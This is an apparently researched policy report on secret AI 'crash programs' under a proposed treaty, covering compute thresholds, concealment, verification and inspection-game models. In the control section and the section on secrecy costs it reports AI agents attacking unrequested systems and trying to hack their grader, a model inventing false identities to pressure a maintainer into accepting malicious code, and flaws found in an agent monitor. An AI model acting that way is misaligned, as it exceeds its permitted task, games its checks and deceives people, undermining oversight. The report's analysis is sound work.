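# Secret Crash AI Programs: Breakout, Concealment and Verification Under an AI Treaty

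## Secret AI programs, treaty limits and breakout

Some researchers and heads of AI companies want states to agree on limits to how far or how fast anyone may develop the most powerful AI systems. As with earlier arms control agreements, a government might sign and then continue in secret, or refuse to sign and race ahead while the others hold back. A secret crash program is a concentrated effort to produce a forbidden AI system before anyone else can react.

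Suppose two rival powers agree that neither will train an AI system above a certain size. Each reports its large data centers, where developers train and run AI, and lets the other monitor them. But one government leaves 10,000 AI chips out of its report and installs them in a building the inspectors don't know about. It follows every rule at the reported sites, so even the most careful inspectors find nothing wrong there. Meanwhile, engineers in the hidden building train a system well past the limit. A defector may alert the rival in the second month, or the rival may not find out until a year later, when the system is already in use.

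A declared site is a building that a state has reported and opened to monitoring; every other site is undeclared. A covert program is an AI project that its owners conceal from inspectors and rivals, either in breach of a limit or for a state that never accepted the limit. Verification is how the parties check each other's compliance. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes its purpose as letting the two countries slow down together without having to trust each other naively.

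Breakout time runs from the decision to cheat until the forbidden capability exists, so it includes the months a government spends gathering chips and staff as well as the training itself. Detection is timely if it comes early enough for others to stop the violation or offset it. The defector in the second month might allow that, but the discovery a year later probably would not. Even a program that nobody finds in time may not gain its owner much. A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer resist the leader or catch up, so a government whose rivals catch up after half a year does not have one.

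### How training works and what a FLOP total measures

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with random values, feed in text cut into word fragments called tokens, and have the model predict each next token. Software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the prediction error. After trillions of tokens, the model can hold a conversation or write a program, and developers usually train it further on tasks where they can score the result.

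Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP over the whole run gives the size of the run. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The treaty proposals count the total.) For ordinary language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations make the prediction, and four work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

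Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, and a chip with twice its performance counts as two. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and in practice developers get perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, one H100 would need 79 years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand would need 29 days. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally wire them together with very fast links in one place.

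The 10,000 H100s in the example's hidden building would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days and reach about 6 × 10^25, sixty times as much, in six months. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, about what ten thousand American homes use. That is modest for an AI data center but a lot for a building disguised as something else.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a limit, and the running example below, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter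 than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades.

The draft centers on two compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which an agreement bans or monitors activity.

| Size of a new training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7 hours |
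| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors the run | 7 hours to 29 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 29 days |

The draft would also require clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, to be registered and kept at monitored sites. A cluster of 16 H100s could cross the lower threshold in under three weeks but would need five years of continuous work to reach the ban. The limit is therefore low enough that training a banned model in a reasonable time would take far more hardware than the draft allows outside monitored sites. At the same price per chip, the 10,000 chips in the hidden building would cost around $300 million, which many governments and quite a few companies could afford.

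Scher and colleagues note that developers had already exceeded the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP by the time of writing. Training used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could go on using existing models under the agreement, but new training at that scale would be forbidden. The thresholds are deliberately cautious guesses, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. A fixed cap would also allow more capable models each year as researchers find better algorithms and data, and the draft lets the parties revise the numbers. It also restricts research, outlawing work that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A few dozen researchers developing a forbidden training method on a small cluster would therefore count as a covert program, and they would not need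 a power-hungry building that could be detected.

Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what their owners do with them. Intelligence services and police would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Penalties would range from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project.

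The draft acknowledges that the political will for all this does not exist. It also says the plan would be sufficient "if implemented today", in late 2025, but that advances in AI could weaken it. That caveat has become more important since then. If a forbidden capability takes less compute to develop each year, a covert program to develop it also needs less.

### Covert programs and open breakout

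A government can break a treaty limit openly instead of running a secret program. In an open breakout, it leaves the agreement or defies it, and speeds up AI development using the chips it had declared. Nuclear arms control involves the same two risks. A state may build a secret enrichment plant, or it may expel the inspectors and use the plant they had been inspecting.

A covert program is harder to detect than an open breakout, but much slower. The 10,000 hidden chips in the example need six months for a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A major power with a million H100-equivalents at declared sites could in theory do the same run in two days, but its rivals would know on the first day, if only because the inspectors had left. The main difficulty with a covert program is therefore detecting it. With an open breakout, the outcome depends on whether the other parties can respond quickly enough, or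 have arranged beforehand that the declared chips cannot easily be switched to forbidden work.

The draft agreement leaves both routes partly open. It lets people keep using today's AI, so very large numbers of chips would stay switched on at declared sites, and a government that took control of them would have most of what it needed to break out. A state could also combine the two routes. It might work out its methods on a small scale at an undeclared site, then switch to an open breakout when it is ready or when somebody finds the site. Its breakout time would then start well before the public break, and rivals who counted from the day the inspectors left would overestimate how much time they had.

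### Who might run such a program

People who discuss cheating often have in mind a major power that signed the treaty and breaks it. Such a state has chips, engineers and a security service able to keep secrets. It is also the state that its rivals watch most closely, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows the American and Chinese governments to gather their own intelligence on each other. Inspectors can count the chips a country imports from the seller's records, but not the chips it makes for itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington allows them, because China is trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that the Chinese were "probably many years behind". If he is right,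 counting chips through a few foreign suppliers still works tolerably well, though it would become less reliable with each year of domestic production.

A weaker state that never joined the agreement can train a large model without breaking any promise, and it has no duty to admit inspectors. It is held back mostly by its distance from the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years. These are rough 2025 estimates of the time needed to reach the current frontier, not superintelligence, but they explain why the draft is meant to apply to every country. A state outside the agreement also doesn't need to own chips, because it can rent computing power while the hardware stays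 where it is. The US Commerce Department's new restrictions of November 2026 address this by covering processors in overseas data centers that Chinese entities can rent.

A company, or a faction inside an army or ministry, might also act without its government. The inspectors could then draw on the state's police, courts and tax records, and the draft relies on national law to deal with such offenders. But outsiders may doubt a government that truthfully blames a rogue laboratory, because one caught running its own covert program would have strong reason to make the same claim. The treaty partners would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the government was responsible.

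### The political situation in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists, so a treaty violation of the kind described above is still hypothetical. The closest US equivalent is a voluntary safety accord that the leaders of six large technology companies signed at the White House, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

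The pressure for some kind of limit has grown all the same. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that safety work needs time to keep up. He proposes three steps:

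1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

This is much less than the draft agreement asks for. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Evaluators inside companies could catch a firm that broke its commitments, but they would not detect a state project at an undisclosed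 site. Under a limit on the pace of development, cheating would mean doing something sooner than agreed that everyone may do later, and even a fairly short secret sprint could be worth the risk.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither proposal would cap training, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The Express Tribune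 described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Many governments at the summit had a different priority. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries would have basic access to compute. The proposal is reasonable, and the pools would be additional sites for a future inspectorate to monitor.

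Talks between Washington and Beijing matter most, since a cap would mean little without both. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The visit still produced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces statements from both governments confirming these. Days later, Trump said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

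The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation. Bessent named a more definite result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but this governs how armies use AI systems and does not limit building them.

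The incident channel could matter for safety, but it would do little against a covert program because it carries only what the sender chooses to report. It is also unclear how the channel will work in practice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said who will staff it or what should follow an alert. The dialogue may have more room to expand. Bessent expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and IFP has recommended that Washington also use it to prepare verification measures with Beijing. Press reports from Shenzhen mention no such measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

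## Strategic arguments on whether a secret lead could be decisive

A government would risk a covert program only if it expected the result to be worth it. In most technologies, a year's head start brings some profit and prestige before rivals copy the product. The argument that AI could be different goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination.

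Bostrom argued that whether a lead is decisive depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. In past races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the second country succeeded a few months to a few years after the first. A gap of that size would hardly matter if the transition took decades, since several projects would be at similar stages throughout. If it took days, the leader could finish the transition before the runner-up had started it.

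World domination is a higher bar than a cheater needs. A lead that left rivals unable to resist or catch up would be tempting enough, but even that requires four conditions to hold:

1. AI speeds up AI research enough to widen a small lead.
2. The lead outlasts the rivals' response.
3. The lead converts into military, cyber or economic power.
4. The cheater can control what it has built.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

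Fast progress alone does not widen a lead. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart, and their systems double in capability every year. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, because better AI does more of the research. After one year the leader is still 1.4 times as capable. After 21 months it is 2.8 times as capable, and six weeks later almost 5 times, although the follower is still six months behind. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what people mean by recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

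The best evidence on whether it has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

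Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

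Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, which is a small sign that it considers its methods valuable. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

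The same trend may reflect a one-time gain that OpenAI and Anthropic got from the same training method at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks much the same. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If most of the acceleration is a one-time gain, it would not keep widening a lead. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Another year of data should help to separate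 the two explanations.

### Algorithms, chips and the hidden building

A covert program has few chips, so its prospects depend heavily on whether progress comes from hardware or from ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

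In May, however, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, had attributed most historical performance gains to using more compute. The two statements cover different periods, so both can be true, but the newer one gives much less reason to think a treaty could be enforced by counting chips. The 10,000 H100s in the hidden building could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

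The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models probably used more compute than that. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, a cheater would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. This estimate rests on several guesses, but it gives roughly the same ten months.

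A cheater might also save compute by starting from an existing model and concentrating on the later stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports from Kaplan's data that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from the later training. A treaty that lets people keep today's models therefore leaves a cheater with a good starting point.

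All of this concerns the cost of training a model once the methods are known. Finding the methods takes experiments, and Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to separate the two inputs:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

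Doubling labor alone, including work done by AI, multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.5. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that after allowing for these chips, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's point about training compute does not refute this, because experiment chips are a separate quantity.

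By this formula, a covert program with as much research labor as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute would advance at about an eighth of the speed. It would need 43 times as much labor to make up the difference. Using AI researchers to supply that labor would also take chips. If a tenth of the chips' peak speed is usable, 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second, but this would leave none of those chips for testing the researchers' ideas. The formula may well break down at such extremes, but the program would still have to split its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

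Small experiments can also mislead because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many algorithmic improvements do little at small scale and a lot at large scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design saves 10 percent in a tiny training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A hidden laboratory that could do only tiny runs might discard such a design. Davidson thinks the effect is probably too small to prevent an intelligence explosion at a big AI company, which can retest its methods at full scale every few months. A covert program could not retest at full scale nearly as often.

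*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. In this model, a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress, and software alone can never produce an intelligence explosion. The second result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence against such an explosion. The model does show that the possibility of one depends heavily on whether AI can find better methods without ever more hardware, which no published data has settled.

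### How long would the lead last?

A secret result loses value as others come closer to matching it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The decline may be much steeper for developers who are catching up with an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it is 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025. A rival that started six months after the cheater would need 2.4 times less compute on Epoch AI's estimate, and almost 8 times less on the 60-fold estimate.

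A major power would also have far more chips, and could repeat the hidden building's ten-month run within days once it knew how. Learning how would be the difficult part, so the cheater's lead would consist mostly of methods and would last until the rival rediscovered or stole them.

Secrecy gives the cheater some protection against rivals catching up. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese developers partly to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query. The rates of catching up also come from an industry in which researchers publish, change employers and study each other's products, so rivals of a secret program might catch up more slowly. Rivals obeying a treaty that restricts research might not try to catch up at all until they discovered the program.

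Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 and that this would be "enormously advantageous". But it also expects the contest to continue, with no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Such a lead falls well short of Bostrom's concept. The leader would also maintain it openly, with better chips, more money and export controls against its rival. A covert program would have to gain its lead without any of these, then defend it against rivals who were no longer restraining their own AI development and might also try sabotage.

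### Turning a lead into power

Cyber operations are the quickest way to use an AI lead, since they need no factories. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The company expects governments to field new capabilities of this kind in "weeks, not years".

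Defenders can also use AI to find security flaws. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, which let the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A covert program would not give defenders that access, so for a time its owner would know of weaknesses that nobody else was looking for. This may be the strongest argument that a short secret lead could matter. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A government could presumably do similar harm on purpose. But harm on that scale would not disarm a nuclear power, and the victim would learn from the attack that the program existed.

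Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominating a major rival. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered three ways AI might remove a country's ability to strike back: finding and destroying its nuclear forces, disabling its command system, and making missile defenses that work. They doubted that AI would easily do any of these. The attack would have to be nearly perfect. If the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it is 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of a nuclear reply. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real target. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a cheater might dominate many of its neighbors even if it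 could not disarm any great power.

Building conventional military power takes a lot of physical work. Drones, for example, require finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving the finished aircraft to where the fighting is (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). AI could shorten the design stage considerably. It could also improve the software in existing drones, and Anthropic's estimate of weeks is most believable for this kind of improvement. A new type of weapon would still need prototypes, trials and production, and satellites can detect large factories. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still kept control of Eastern Europe and tested its own bomb in 1949.

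An economic lead would be the slowest to build and the hardest to hide. The new system can raise a country's output only once companies, hospitals and ministries there use it, and by then the program is no longer secret.

### The case against a decisive lead

Some researchers think that arguments about a decisive lead misunderstand how technology changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the models' capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, a secret laboratory could produce a remarkable system that its country's army and industry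 would need years to use well.

This argument is persuasive for economic power and for most military power. It is weaker for cyber operations, where a small team could use the system directly and the slow institutions would be its targets. If a water company takes months to install a security update, that is the kind of friction Kapoor and colleagues describe, and it would help an attacker. Their preferred remedy, making society more resilient, would shrink the advantage of a secret lead whether or not anyone detected it.

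The researcher Ege Erdil questions the timing. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. A covert program aiming for that would have to stay hidden for about 14 years. If its rivals had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have less than one chance in four of going undetected that long. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil was one of the more skeptical people in the debate, and even this probability is large enough for a government to take seriously.

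Bauschard questions what "leading in AI" means, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots, better cyber defenses or wider use of AI in its factories. He wants anyone who warns of a lead to name the specific ability and explain whether it works outside a benchmark, can beat the other side's countermeasures, and will still matter after the next model release. Many frightening scenarios about covert programs fail these tests. The remaining ones are those in which a specific secret ability, most plausibly in cyber operations, lets one side do something that the other cannot detect or repair in time.

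### Control, and the trap of racing

Even if a covert program succeeds in building a system more capable than any other, its owner still has to keep that system under control. Bauschard argues that people usually contradict themselves on this point, because they warn that AI could escape human control and then assume it will faithfully serve whichever government builds it.

Actual incidents now support the warning. In one, which Amodei cites as one of his two reasons for slowing down, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He says milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

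In his follow-up essay, Amodei writes that control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. A crash program would find it hard to hold a model back, because its purpose is to gain a lead and every month it spends on safety shortens that lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, no plausible covert program would have enough time. A system that its owner can't control may also endanger the countries that kept the treaty.

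*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make a race for superintelligence look necessary also make it self-defeating. People who want their country to race assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But then a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. The racers also have to cut corners on control, and a winning democracy would have concentrated so much power in a few people that it might not remain a democracy. The paper concludes that the great powers are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone hold back and races only because it fears that the others will not.

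Bauschard describes a similar danger of war. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent.

Keeping a program secret seems to reduce the risk of attack, since a rival will not attack a project it doesn't know about. But a rival that discovers the project late will assume that it is nearly finished and that there is no time left to negotiate. A rival may also act on suspicion alone and be wrong.

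The case against racing has serious replies. A government that shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building powerful AI first may accept the dangers of a race rather than lose. Anthropic argues that a wide lead gives the leader room to be careful, whereas a close race pushes everyone to release systems early, and that China is more likely to cooperate on safety while the United States is well ahead. Lifland would pause now and try hard for an international agreement, resuming development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. All three positions depend on what each side can learn about the other. If verification worked well, the trust dilemma would mostly disappear, and so would much of the case for keeping a large lead as insurance.

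### What secrecy costs

The precautions that hide a program also slow it down. A government can recruit only people it trusts to stay silent, and others may notice if famous researchers all stop publishing in the same month. Security officers will also want each team to know as little as possible about the others' work. These restrictions matter a lot while humans still make the most important decisions in training, as METR found at Anthropic. They will matter less as AI takes over more of the research, because the project will depend on fewer people who could resign or talk to journalists.

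A covert program also has no customers. Customers' payments finance the enormous stocks of chips on which companies run experiments, and millions of users quickly find the tasks on which a model fails. A government could probably tolerate the lost revenue, but the lost information would matter more.

Outside testers find problems that developers miss. Bot Mutiny reports that in 2026 the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. In a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. A covert program could set up its own testing team, but the team would share the project's deadlines and answer to the same officials. Faults like these might then first appear when the government put the system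 to real use.

Limiting the use of an AI system to keep it secret also leaves a cheating state uncertain how much advantage it has. Generals have little reason to risk a war on a weapon they have never seen work outside a laboratory, and trials wide enough to show whether it works at scale would be hard to keep secret, because many more people would have to know about it.

### How far argument can settle the question

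The conditions for a decisive advantage are connected, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied together. An AI that improved itself very quickly would leave rivals less time to respond and would be better at designing weapons, but it would probably also be harder to control. If each condition had an even chance and all were independent, a covert program would gain a decisive advantage about 6 percent of the time. With the same even chances, connected conditions could give a much higher or much lower result depending on how strong the connections are, and no one has observed a case from which to estimate their strength.

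This kind of reasoning shows that governments cannot infer military dominance from a high benchmark score, or a lead from a hidden stock of chips. It can also identify what to measure. Of the four conditions, only the acceleration of research has had anything close to a direct measurement, and that was at one company, with most of the evidence redacted. Governments have to rely on judgment for the other three, and their judgment may be poor. A leader who believes that a secret lead would be decisive has a motive to cheat, and a rival who shares the belief has a motive to strike first, whether or not the belief is correct.

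## Game-theory models of cheating, detection and punishment

A leader who wants a secret lead still has to weigh the chance of discovery and how rivals would respond. Game theorists have studied this decision since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on inspection games. In these models, one party decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector checks whether it has.

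*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for riding without one is €60. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket whenever the chance of a check is above 3/60, or 5 percent. The transport company can therefore deter fare-dodging without checking everyone, as long as it has enough inspectors to keep the chance of a check above that level.

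### The deterrence condition

The arms control version of the game has three outcomes for the inspected state. If it complies, it gets 0. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains G. If the inspectors catch it, it suffers a penalty P. When p is the chance that they catch it, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × P

Complying is the better choice when this is below zero, which rearranges to

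p > G / (G + P)

A rational state cheats only if its chance of detection is lower than G/(G+P), where G is its gain from cheating undetected and P is its penalty if caught. If the gain equals the penalty, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch more than 90 percent, and if it is 99 times the penalty, more than 99 percent. Both G and P depend on how the government considering cheating values each outcome, so an outsider's estimate of the damage from sanctions may be far from P.

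Raising the required detection rate from 90 to 99 percent cuts the share of violations that inspectors may miss from one in ten to one in a hundred. Doubling the penalty in the 99 percent case would let inspectors miss about 2 percent instead of 1.

The formula assumes that a penalty always follows detection. If inspectors find 95 percent of violations but governments punish only 80 percent of those, the chance of punishment is 76 percent. Assuming an unpunished cheater keeps its gain, the penalty then deters gains up to about three times its size, compared with 19 times if governments punished every violation found.

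The political scientist George Tsebelis showed why threatening severe penalties can fail to let a treaty use fewer inspectors. As Spengler explains, heavier penalties deter cheating if the chance of detection is fixed, but real inspectors adjust their effort. When penalties rise, inspectors expect less cheating and check less, so the amount of cheating need not fall.

Avenhaus finds a similar problem when inspections can produce false alarms. If the state always complies, inspections produce only false alarms, which harm both sides, so the inspector would rather stop. But if the inspector stops, the state would rather cheat. The solution is for the inspector to announce a level of checking in advance, credibly, and keep to it even when inspections find no violations. This is a reason to write the number of inspections into an AI treaty, since a finance ministry will want to cut them after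 ten uneventful years.

### The effect of time

Inspectors can help to stop a covert program only if they find it before it finishes, so a shorter program gives them less chance. If they have a 50 percent chance of finding a program in any one year, their chance of finding it within t years is 1 − 0.5^t. At that rate, they would find 75 percent of two-year programs but only about 29 percent of six-month ones. The 10,000 hidden H100s in the running example would need almost ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would give inspectors a 44 percent chance of finding the program in time.

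Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, build this deadline into the game as a "critical time", the longest interval in which inspectors can detect a violation and still meet the treaty's purpose. A short critical time raises the yearly detection rate that a treaty needs very steeply:

| Length of program | Caught in time at 50% a year | Yearly rate needed to catch 90% | Yearly rate needed to catch 99% |
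|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 months | 44% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 2 years | 75% | 68% | 90% |

These figures assume the chance of discovery is the same every month. In practice, a government may be easier to catch while it is buying chips and fitting out a building than while it is running the machines. Longer preparation gives inspectors more months to detect the program, provided they can see any of that preparation.

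Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, sets a deadline of about two years for finding hidden chips. A cheater would gain nothing by starting a longer run, because a rival who waited for better hardware and methods would overtake it. Parshall assumes that under a treaty hardware value improves 6 percent a year, algorithms 50 percent and spending 3 percent. The longest run worth starting is then

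1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

That is an upper limit, and a cheater with enough chips will finish sooner. Better algorithms also shorten every run. If they improved by 50 percent a year, the ten-month run would take under seven months if started a year later, and the inspectors' chance of detecting it would fall from 44 to 32 percent. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates for today's unrestricted industry, the run would take less than two months and the chance would be 9 percent. Under a treaty that didn't slow research, the detection rate would have to keep rising for inspectors to have the same chance of catching a cheater.

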